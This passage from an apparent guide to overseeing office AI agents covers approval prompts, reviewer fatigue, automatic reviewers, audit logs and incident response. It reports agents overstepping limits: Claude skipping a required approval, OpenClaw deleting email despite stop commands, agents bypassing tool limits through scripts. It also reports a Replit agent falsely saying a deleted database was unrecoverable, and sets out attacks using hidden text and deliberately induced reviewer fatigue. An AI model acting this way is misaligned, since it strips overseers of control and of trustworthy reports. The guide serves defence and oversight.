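
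Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

The survey gives some idea of which prompts are worth keeping. Of the respondents, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Asking about every file the agent opens therefore takes up users' attention with requests they are inclined to grant anyway.

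Office staff may have a harder job than these programmers. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The distributor's analyst can't simply refuse that access, because the agent needs the suppliers' emails to start the monthly report.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out what fatigue does to safety. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have seen a certain number of prompts, C, and then gets worse with each further one. After ℓ prompts, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

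reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A model scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C prompts, then tires and starts to miss some. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th prompt and 20% from the 65th onwards. The model therefore has to send enough actions that dangerous ones don't run unseen, but not so many that the tired reviewer approves them.

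| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages that get through are so high because Turan chose 125 difficult programming actions, such as disguised commands to delete files. The general result also follows from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. If people get tired in this way, asking about everything can't be the safest policy. But nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers, so the safest shares in the table can't be used to decide how often an office agent should ask.

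In the model, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Suppose a hostile file leads the agent through 50 harmless steps before a harmful one, and the system requests approval for 88% of the harmless steps. The harmful request is then the 45th prompt, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If the system requests approval for only 26% of the harmless steps, the reviewer is still alert and refuses the harmful one.

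The distributor's agent could tire the analyst even without an attacker. If it asked before opening each of 43 emails and before entering each of 40 price lists in the sheet, she would see 83 prompts before the one about sending the slides. Under Turan's formula with C at 25, she would then catch a wrong recipient only 20% of the time. She may well do better, but the company has no reason to show her so many prompts.

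### Prompts that show the consequence

An alert reviewer can still make a bad decision if the approval prompt leaves out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the distributor's work. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user had approved the auditor as a recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't tell from the prompt that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

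The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and split them into four groups, each shown a different kind of prompt. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The third and fourth kinds of prompt gave the same facts, but the fourth also highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence above the buttons, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

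| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

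Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seems to have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points compared with the log, after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence didn't help when the problem depended on several linked steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

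Better prompts also take about twice as long to answer as short ones. At 33 seconds each, the analyst's 83 prompts would take 46 minutes, which is most of the time the agent saves her. Such prompts are practical for one or two important actions in a run. Unsafe requests are far rarer in real offices than in this study, so employees will probably be less watchful than the volunteers.

A consequence statement is useful only if it is true, so Hossain and colleagues didn't let the agent write it. Separate software recorded the tool calls and tracked which files the agent had made from which others. Office products may not offer this yet, and asking the agent to explain what it is about to send would produce only the agent's own account. So the analyst should open the attachment before she approves the email.

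The same tracking software can also enforce a standing rule without a person's approval for each action. When it blocked every action that it classified as forbidden or couldn't trace, the number of successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small open model, and from 58 to 7 with another. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. When the records had gaps, completion fell to 76.7% because the software blocked whatever it couldn't trace. A company whose agent works through a browser or a poorly documented connector will probably have such gaps.

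### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

An automatic reviewer can approve a bad action or block a good one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Turan had Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, score the 125 programming actions for risk. Catching every dangerous action required blocking nearly all the safe ones. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, did only slightly better.

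This is difficult partly because people disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The three agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Turan wrote the correct answers alone, so some of an automatic reviewer's apparent errors may be differences of opinion with Turan.

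In Yan's experiment, Sonnet 5 caught all seven overreach actions but also flagged three of the 11 necessary ones, such as moving a promotional email to the trash. Seven actions are too few to establish much, since a reviewer that misses 30% of overreach would still catch all seven about 8% of the time. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a stress test of Claude Code's automatic mode in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

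OpenAI's tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra suggest that how much a reviewer helps depends on the agent it watches. Adding a reviewer cut misbehaviour by about 80% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol but by only 25% for Astra, which misbehaved much less to begin with. The few mistakes a better model makes may be the ones another model finds hardest to recognise, although the tests don't establish this.

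Attackers can also target a reviewer that reads the supplier's email, because it sees the same hidden text as the agent. Yan's reviewer saw only the user's request, the preceding scene and a neutral description of the action. This is probably safer than showing it everything, but nobody tested it against attacks.

A buyer should ask a vendor how often its reviewer misses actions that overreach and how often it stops proper ones. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a month, and 50 of them overreach. A reviewer that misses 20% of those 50 lets ten through. If it also stops 2% of the proper actions and passes them to employees, the employees will see about 1,000 unnecessary prompts a month, and approval fatigue will return.

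### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that avoid the weaknesses of all three arrangements. In the 21 proposals they surveyed, they found three recurring aims:

- Low effort for the user, for example by letting her write a rule in ordinary language or having a model predict it (12 proposals).
- Formal rules, written in a notation precise enough for software to check (11 proposals).
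- Deterministic enforcement, in which the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer. This can come from ordinary code or from a person who answers each prompt (12 proposals).

None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three aims. The aims tend to conflict because a sentence such as "don't share anything sensitive" is easy to write but leaves a model to decide what "sensitive" means. Prudentia, the system that plans around rules on untrusted data, came close but still needed many decisions from its user. Michael and Roesner believe a system could technically achieve all three. No proposal included a proof that its enforcement software worked correctly, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

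The five commercial agents did better at letting users change their settings, but users could hardly see or control the automatic reviewers. In tests in May and June 2026, users of ChatGPT's ordinary chat had to approve every action its permission settings covered and could not approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's Codex had an automatic reviewer that users could turn on or off, but only for all tools at once.

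In Claude's chat, Michael and Roesner set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked Claude to write an email. Claude created the draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

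This behaviour is defensible, since the user had just requested an email, a draft is easy to delete, and people learn to ignore prompts that ask whether they want what they just requested. But an administrator who chooses "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a person to approve the action, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't withdraw that permission from the session. A new session started without that permission, but Cowork still had access if she reopened the old one. An employee who has finished a job involving sensitive files should start a new session and delete the old one, if she can.

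### Current approval settings

Anthropic now lets users choose an approval mode. According to Anthropic, Claude in Chrome pauses before each action in "Manually approve" mode, and the user allows or denies it. In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude keeps working, reviews each action for safety and blocks those it considers unsafe. Cowork has modes with the same names, and owners of Team and Enterprise plans control them with organisation-wide settings. The table gives the defaults as Anthropic described them in late November 2026.

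| Setting in Cowork | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Allow "Always allow" for connector tools | Off | While it is off, employees have to approve connector tools that can write in each task, and can't approve them for all future tasks |
| Allow "Automatically approve" mode | On | Employees can choose to have Claude review actions in their place |
| Start new tasks in "Automatically approve" mode | On | New tasks on Team plans start in this mode as Anthropic introduces it. On Enterprise plans they still start in "Manually approve", except in Chrome's side panel |

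Having "Always allow" off doesn't mean that a person approves every email the agent sends. By default, employees can also switch to a mode in which Claude decides, and on a Team plan they may start in that mode. Employees who have already picked a mode keep it, and the setting for new tasks doesn't affect scheduled ones.

It is less clear whether setting a connector tool to "Needs approval" guarantees a prompt in automatic mode. Anthropic's Cowork guide for Team and Enterprise plans doesn't mention that setting. The course *2.2 Modes and Governance* says that in automatic mode "Needs approval" means Claude decides. Hartherz's *Claude*, a developer's short note on connectors, also warns that the setting implies permission in automatic mode. Neither source is official, but both fit what Michael and Roesner saw in the summer.

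The distributor can test in five minutes whether automatic mode skips the approval prompt. An administrator sets the "send email" tool to "Needs approval", starts a task in each mode and asks Claude to send a harmless message to a colleague. If the message goes out in automatic mode without a prompt, the distributor should either block the tool or turn off automatic mode, which removes that mode from employees' menus. The administrator should also ask for two emails in one task, because approval "per task" may mean that approving the first also approves the second.

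According to the same course, automatic mode still prompts a person before Claude gains access to a new folder, deletes files in a folder it can already access or creates a scheduled task. If automatic mode keeps blocking actions, it goes back to prompting at each step. An administrator should test these behaviors too before relying on them.

Other Anthropic products have different defaults. Anthropic explains that when an employee asks Claude for something in a shared channel, Claude shows her a private prompt before it first uses her connectors for that task. If she chooses "Allow", Claude does the work in automatic mode and checks with her again only before posting something that looks sensitive. She may not realize that she is approving the whole task rather than a single search.

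For agents that a company builds on Anthropic's developer platform, tools from MCP servers need approval by default, while the built-in tools run without it. Anthropic says the approval requirement is there so that tools added to a server later don't run before anyone has approved them. A company that switches a server to automatic approval loses this protection, so it should do this only for servers it controls.

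### An approval table for the monthly report

When the distributor chose the work, it identified which steps can do lasting harm. It can now have each step approved by whoever is best able to judge it.

| Step | Who decides | How the company arranges it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the suppliers' emails and price lists | Standing rule: allow | The agent can open only the suppliers' folder |
| Run a script to read a scanned price list | Automatic reviewer | The script runs in the sandbox, with no network destinations allowed |
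| Update the supplier sheet and make the slides | Standing rule: allow | The company saves a copy of the sheet first, and the analyst checks the finished work |
| Open a folder that isn't part of the job | Analyst | A prompt names the folder |
| Email the slides to the 12 managers | Analyst | The agent has no tool for sending, so she sends the draft herself |
| Email a supplier | Standing rule: never | The same missing tool prevents it |
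| Delete files or change who can open them | Standing rule: never | An administrator blocks these tools |

Under this plan, a normal month produces no prompts. A prompt means the agent is attempting something unusual, and the analyst is more likely to read it than the eighty-fourth prompt of the morning. The plan also works for night runs, because a request for a new folder can wait until she arrives. An "ask" rule on a step that occurs every month would stop every night run halfway.

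The distributor may later want the agent to send the slides itself. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as one that allows messages to a recipient the user has approved many times but still requires approval for new ones. Here, the rule would allow emails only to the 12 managers, and the hook described earlier would check the recipients. Twelve good months would be a reasonable condition, but the distributor should count only the months in which the analyst compared the slides with the price lists, not those in which she approved the slides without opening them.

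If the agent gets the sending tool and the distributor wants a person to approve each email, the analyst will probably have to work in "Manually approve" mode. She would then also see prompts about scripts and other steps that she can't judge well. Sending a finished draft herself takes a few seconds, so the distributor would gain very little from letting the agent do it.

Whichever arrangement the company chooses, it should check that the person approving actions is still reviewing them carefully. IT and the analyst's manager could occasionally put a deliberate mistake in the draft, such as a thirteenth recipient who knows about the test, or a slide from last month. The analyst should know that these tests happen, but not when. If she sends the draft without noticing the mistake, the company needs a rule that blocks that kind of mistake automatically, because asking her to be more careful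 is unlikely to work for long.

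## Recording and reviewing what agents did

Under the distributor's approval plan, the agent triggers no prompts in a normal month, so nobody watches most of its work. If it opens the wrong file or enters a wrong price, someone has to find the mistake afterwards by checking records. The company has to know which agents it has before it can set up those records.

### What an agent registry holds

An agent registry is an organisation's inventory of its agents, with their owners, tools and permissions. The distributor's entry for its monthly report agent might name the purchasing analyst as the owner and a colleague in IT as her deputy. It would also record that the agent runs in Claude Cowork with version 1.4.1 of the supplier-report plugin, works through the analyst's accounts, and can write to the supplier sheet but can't send email. A spreadsheet is adequate for three such agents, but it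 will be incomplete once employees build their own, because some of them will forget to add a row.

Microsoft Agent 365 fills in much of its registry automatically. Microsoft says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since the product launched in May 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of how many agents do regular work. Each customer's total includes agents made by Microsoft and its partners, so the same ready-made agent may count once for every company that has it.

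Agents that a company publishes in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, appear in the registry automatically. Developers can register an agent built elsewhere by adding Microsoft's software kit to it. An administrator can also connect an outside platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Salesforce Agentforce, and copy in its list of agents. According to Microsoft's instructions as of June 2026, an administrator had to start each copy by hand, so new agents on those platforms did not appear until the next copy. The key for Amazon Bedrock also needed permission to run and delete agents, so anyone who stole it could do the same. In November, Microsoft announced connections without stored keys for some platforms.

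The registry shows what each connected agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. It also shows what people asked the agent, what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but only on supported platforms. A company can therefore have a complete list of agents and no record of their actions. Microsoft's table of partner products has separate columns for "Registered" and "Observable", so buyers who need a record of actions can check the "Observable" column.

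The registry also flags agents that have no owner, carry a serious security risk or produce errors in conversations. According to Microsoft, as of June, only two administrator roles could assign an owner, and the registry included unpublished drafts only from Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents.

At launch, Agent 365 cost $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. That would be $75 a month for the distributor's five pilot users and $6,000 if all 400 employees used agents. Microsoft says an administrator role is enough to view the list, but some of the controls need a licence. The announced connection to Anthropic covers Claude Managed Agents but not Cowork, so the distributor would probably still have to record its own agent by hand and should start with the spreadsheet.

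### Finding unregistered agents

An employee can install an agent on her computer without telling anyone. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) explains that security teams easily miss these agents because they run as ordinary processes. Microsoft's security software, Defender, recognised more than 20 types of agent in June, and *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft was raising the number to 60 in October. The June list included the desktop apps for Claude and ChatGPT, as well as OpenClaw, whose registry held hundreds of hostile skills.

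For each agent it finds, Defender records the version, the user, the device, the MCP servers and whether the agent approves its own actions. It can also map what the user's account can reach. The map shows what the agent could open, but not whether it opened anything. IT should first review self-approving agents on the computers of people with broad access.

Microsoft's inventory counts one agent for each combination of user, device and agent type. If a programmer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory has one entry. The count helps a company find software, but not work out how many jobs it has handed to agents.

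Defender also misses some agents. Microsoft's June instructions required a Windows computer enrolled in Defender, a particular licence and Microsoft's own antivirus program in active mode. But Shteinberg's announcement the same month included Macs, so a company that uses them should install a known agent on one and check whether Defender detects it. Enrolling company computers doesn't reveal agents on employees' personal laptops or agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud.

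Agents missing from the registry still need access to something, such as an employee's mailbox. The mail provider lists the outside programs that employees have allowed into their mailboxes, and an administrator can compare this list with the registry. Expense claims for AI subscriptions are another easy place to look.

Microsoft is also previewing a stronger response, in which its device-management software can mark a computer with an unapproved agent as noncompliant and so cut it off from company data (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). This seems right for software the company has banned. But an analyst who loses access to her files on the day a report is due will probably hide the next agent more carefully, so for anything else it would be better to give employees two weeks to register what they use.

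### A record of one email

A useful record includes who made the request, which agent and plugin version did the work, which account the agent used, what it read and changed, and who or what approved each change. The table shows an invented record for the distributor's email to the managers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | December supplier report, 1 December 2026, 07:00 |
| Who asked | The purchasing analyst, through a schedule she created on 2 November |
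| Request | "Update the supplier sheet, make the slides and draft the email to the managers" |
| Agent | Claude Cowork in the cloud, with the name and version of the model |
| Plugin | supplier-report 1.4.1, from the reviewed copy |
| Account | The analyst's own mail and file accounts |
| Read | 40 price lists and November's sheet, each with its file name and version |
| Changed | Supplier sheet, version 14 to version 15; one new slide file; one new email draft |
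| Approval of the changes | Standing rule for the sheet and slides; no other approval |
| Refused | One attempt to open the Freight folder, refused by the analyst at 08:50 |
| Check | The analyst compared the slides with the price lists, 09:05 to 09:21 |
| Sent | By the analyst at 09:22, to 12 named managers, with the slide file's fingerprint |

The last line distinguishes the agent's work from the analyst's, which the mail service's own log can't do. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If a manager complains about a wrong price, anyone can use the fingerprint to check whether his slides are the ones the analyst sent or an edited copy.

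The log lists files and versions but doesn't copy the prices, so that it doesn't become another place to steal them from. The agent shouldn't write the log, because its account of a run may be wrong, and it shouldn't have permission to change the log.

### Where Claude's records come from

Anthropic offers three sources for such a record, but none covers everything. The table shows what each covers in Cowork as of late November 2026.

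| | Compliance API | OpenTelemetry | Endpoint sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | The content of sessions | A stream of events, such as tool calls, file access and people's approval decisions | Activity inside the virtual machine on an employee's computer |
| Cloud sessions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local sessions | Yes, on Enterprise plans | Yes | Yes, in beta on macOS and Windows |
| Best use | Finding out what somebody asked and what Claude answered | Raising an alarm when something unusual happens | Spotting hostile code |

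The event stream is the easiest to search, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. The sensor detects less than its name suggests. It would report a script that reads a scanned price list but would probably miss the agent opening a payroll file, because Cowork's own file tools run outside the virtual machine.

Cowork keeps the history of local sessions on the employee's computer, where Anthropic's normal retention rules don't apply and administrators can't delete it centrally. If the distributor promises a supplier that it will delete old prices after a year, somebody has to clear them from each computer that ran the report locally.

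Records may also become unavailable before anyone reviews them. Anthropic says the Compliance API returns only the last 30 days of sessions for organisations that use its US health-privacy settings, or fewer if the organisation keeps data for a shorter time. It's unclear whether other organisations face the same limit. Under this limit, the records for the first two of three monthly reports could be gone by the time of a quarterly review, so the distributor should export each run's records within a few days.

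OpenAI has offered a Compliance API for ChatGPT Enterprise since 2024, and its coding agent Codex can send OpenTelemetry events. Defender can find the ChatGPT and Codex apps on employees' computers. These records may not cover every kind of agent. Workspace agents in Slack need the closest attention because of their shared connections.

With either vendor, the distributor can find the gaps by running the report once and trying to complete the table above from the logs alone. It can then ask the vendor about any line it can't fill in.

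### How many actions to review

Nobody can read every record, so the company should review a random sample of ordinary actions and every action that could do serious harm. Suppose a share p of the agent's actions are wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen actions are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewer needs that number to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

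If 5% of actions are wrong, the answer is 59. If 1% are wrong, it is 299.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error she looks at. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action still let about 40% of the unwanted ones through. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors needs a much larger sample.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions to review if the reviewer catches every error | Actions to review if she catches 60% |
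|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The formula is based on an unlimited number of actions, so a reviewer can check fewer when the batch is small. If the sheet has received 400 price lists in ten months and the agent entered four of them wrongly, checking 211 lists at random gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The distributor could check one randomly chosen row from each of its 40 suppliers every month and would pass 299 rows in eight months. Errors tend to cluster by layout, and this sample covers every supplier's layout. Somebody other than the analyst should pick the rows, using a random number generator because people tend to pick the rows at the top. The reviewer opens the original price list and marks each row "correct", "wrong" or "can't tell". If several rows are marked "can't tell", the records need improving. If she finds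 a wrong row, she should look for the same mistake in that supplier's other months before drawing the next sample.

A random sample often misses rare, serious actions. In the earlier example, where a company's agents take 50,000 actions a month and overreach in 50 of them, a sample of 299 actions would include at least one of those 50 only 26% of the time. Someone should therefore also review every email to outsiders, every deletion, every change to file access, and every use of a folder outside the job. If there are 200 of these a month and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them and the random sample would take almost 17 hours a month.

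The distributor's list is much shorter because its agent isn't allowed to do most of these things. An entry would mean a limit had failed, so someone should look at it the same day.

### When the reviewers stop noticing

All of this depends on reviewers who pay attention and still know the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens both their attention and their knowledge. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises, so she is least prepared in the rare case when she has to step in. After a year of approving the agent's reports, the analyst may no longer remember which supplier quotes per pallet.

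They also describe a feedback loop. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, that model may learn to write more such summaries, which makes its mistakes harder to spot.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from people doing other kinds of work, such as students using chatbots, essay writers and programmers supervising coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Their reply shows that the analyst's job is harder, but not how quickly she will get worse at it.

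Their paper is a position paper and tests none of its remedies. Some draw on earlier studies, and two are the writers' own ideas.

| Remedy | What it rests on | What the distributor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work goes through | A 2024 paper on what effective oversight requires | Have someone in finance review the samples |
| Rotate people between assisted and unassisted work | A 1996 study of how allocating tasks affects people who monitor automated systems | Have the analyst make every fourth report by hand |
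| Track hasty approvals | Studies from 2024 and 2025 on decisions made with AI help | Compare the length of her checks over several months |
| Track how often reviewers disagree with the agent | A 2017 study of alert fatigue in a clinical computer system | Count her corrections per report |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal | Note whether she opens the original price lists |
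| Track whether the agent's style changes as its user tires | A new proposal | Nothing yet, since one report a month is too little data |

None of this shows that the remedies work for office agents. Separating the roles and making some reports by hand still seem worth doing, because they cost little and don't depend on anyone noticing their own fatigue. Reports made by hand also give the company something fresh to compare with the agent's work. With only 400 employees, the distributor may struggle to find a second person who understands supplier prices, and a reviewer who doesn't understand them will approve almost anything.

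Signs of hasty approval are harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. If the analyst's check shrinks from 16 minutes to three, she is spending 4.5 seconds on each of 40 price lists, which is too little time to compare them properly. A fall from 16 minutes to 11 may only mean that she has got better at checking. The planted mistakes described earlier test her checking more directly. The company can test the agent similarly by removing one supplier's price list and seeing whether the agent reports it missing.

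### Watching the agent without watching the employee

Many of these records also contain personal information about the employee. The analyst's session may include a question about sick leave or a draft complaint about her manager, and an administrator can retrieve that content through the Compliance API. When Claude uses a browser, Anthropic's automated safety checks can process the latest screenshot of the page, and Anthropic can keep a copy. If the analyst opens her bank account in that browser, the screenshot could show it.

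Mitchell and colleagues call tracking reviewers a form of workplace surveillance and warn that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. This would also make the data unreliable, because an analyst who knows that her manager counts the minutes she spends checking slides can leave them open while she does something else.

Still, the company needs records. Without them, it couldn't tell after a leak which suppliers' prices the agent had read, and the analyst couldn't show that the agent had made the mistake and not her. Giving agents separate identities lets a company examine an agent's actions without reading everything its user did.

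The distributor could use the event stream for routine review and leave the content of sessions closed. Two people, one from outside the analyst's department, would have to agree to open a session and write down why. Reviewers would see a code instead of her name unless they needed to ask her something. Managers wouldn't receive individual review times, and the company would promise in writing not to use them in appraisals. It might delete routine events after six months and keep the short record of each report for as long as its contracts require.

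Employment and privacy law differs between countries, so the distributor needs legal advice before it switches any of this on. It should also tell employees exactly what it records and who can see it. If they think every question reaches their manager, some will move their work to a personal account, where the distributor has no records.

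## Stopping an agent and undoing its work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

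Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine. The agent then wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Soon afterwards, a speaker in Barcelona said it had deleted her entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). That exaggerates the loss, because people can usually recover archived and recently trashed email.

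The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the program had to compact the conversation, which means shortening its earlier parts to make room for more. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process.

Yue's instruction was only text in a conversation, and so were her first attempts to stop the agent. Yan cites the case as a sign that such an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit. If her mail connector had lacked tools for deleting and archiving, the agent couldn't have used it to delete or archive any email, even after losing her instruction. Afterwards the agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to get approval first. That rule may be harder to lose in compaction, but it still works only if the model reads and follows it.

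A test release from OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "please do not do that to my inbox" might not work. An employee in a panic may not remember the exact wording, so a company should show its staff where the stop button is.

### The order of response

Suppose the distributor's agent starts overwriting old price lists. The company should respond in this order.

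| Step | What the distributor does | What this step doesn't stop or repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt the run | The analyst presses stop, or IT ends the program | Scheduled runs, other open sessions and perhaps helper agents |
| 2. Revoke the agent's tokens | IT withdraws the agent's access at the mail provider and file store | Work in local folders or in a browser where she is signed in; an access token may also work until it expires |
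| 3. Disable the plugin or connector | An administrator blocks it for the whole company | Sessions that have already loaded it |
| 4. Preserve the records | IT exports the session and the event log, and copies the plugin's files | Any harm already done |
| 5. List the affected items | IT compares the files, sharing settings and sent mail with their state before the run | Copies that other people have made |
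| 6. Restore | IT brings back the earlier files and settings | Orders that managers placed on the strength of a wrong price |
| 7. Notify | The owner tells the managers and suppliers affected | Recipients can keep what they received |

Staff must revoke the agent's access before they restore any files, or it may overwrite them again. They should also save the records of the run before restoring anything, because repairs can change the evidence. If a manager is about to sign a contract with a wrong price, however, someone should phone him immediately rather than finish these steps first. If halting the run takes more than a minute, a second person should start revoking the agent's access tokens without waiting for it to stop.

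Stopping an agent halfway can leave a sheet only partly updated, with 17 new prices and 23 old ones, for example. This is usually easier to repair than a full set of wrong changes, provided the company saved a copy of the sheet before the agent started.

Scheduled runs are easy to forget, and closing a laptop may only delay them. In February 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's explanation that Cowork skipped a scheduled task if the computer was asleep or the app was closed, then ran it once the computer woke or the app reopened. An analyst who shut her laptop on Friday to stop a faulty report could have restarted it by opening the lid on Monday. In the cloud version, closing the laptop doesn't stop the run, so she would have to pause or delete the schedule.

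Ending the program may not stop the task either. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), a September version resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. Someone who ends the program, as Yue did, should therefore cancel the task before starting the program again.

The main window may look idle while a helper agent is still working. IT should watch the event log until the tool calls stop, and check again ten minutes later.

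An old Cowork session may also still have its folder permissions when somebody reopens it. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that they could permanently remove that access only by using the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. After an incident, the distributor could move the folder somewhere the agent can't reach, and export the old session before deleting it.

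An agent's own account of the damage it has done is unreliable. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database and told him he couldn't restore it. Replit's saved checkpoints did restore it. The distributor should check the file store's version history before believing an agent that says the old files are gone.

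### Cutting off the agent without locking out the employee

The distributor's agent works through the analyst's accounts. An administrator in a hurry might disable her account, which would stop much of the agent's access but also lock her out of the mailbox, and she can probably spot a wrong price fastest. Withdrawing only the agent product's consent is more precise, but if the agent also uses a browser where she is signed in, IT has to block that access separately.

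If the agent has its own identity, IT can disable it without disabling the employee's. Microsoft gave this as a reason for its new agent controls in November 2026, saying that security teams could restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps her own access. This works only for services that check the agent's identity, so it does not stop the agent from opening a folder on her computer under her name.

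When several agents share one identity, disabling it stops all of them. If the supplier report and the payroll checks share an identity, disabling it over a bad price list could hold up payroll, so IT may hesitate to do so.

### A study of 290 reports of damaged files

Most of the evidence on how these incidents end comes from programmers. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction.

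The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports (58%), the program around it to 218 (75%), and the user's review of its actions to 105 (36%).

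The most common model fault, found in 130 reports, was an action that didn't match what the user wanted. One agent deleted files it was supposed to archive. In another case, the agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which "~" also stands for. Models failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the conversation, as Yue's did. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't fix this, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has.

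The programs surrounding the agent often blocked one way of doing something but left another open. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a limit on its built-in file tools by running a command that did what the limit was meant to prevent. A company that disables a connector during an incident should therefore check whether the agent can still reach the same files through a script or a browser.

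In 80 of the 105 reports where user review failed, actions ran under automatic approval, so there was no real review. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some reports had both problems.

The figures on recovery cover only the incidents and attacks where the outcome was known.

| Outcome | Share |
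|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Partly lost for good | 17% |
| Entirely lost | 23% |

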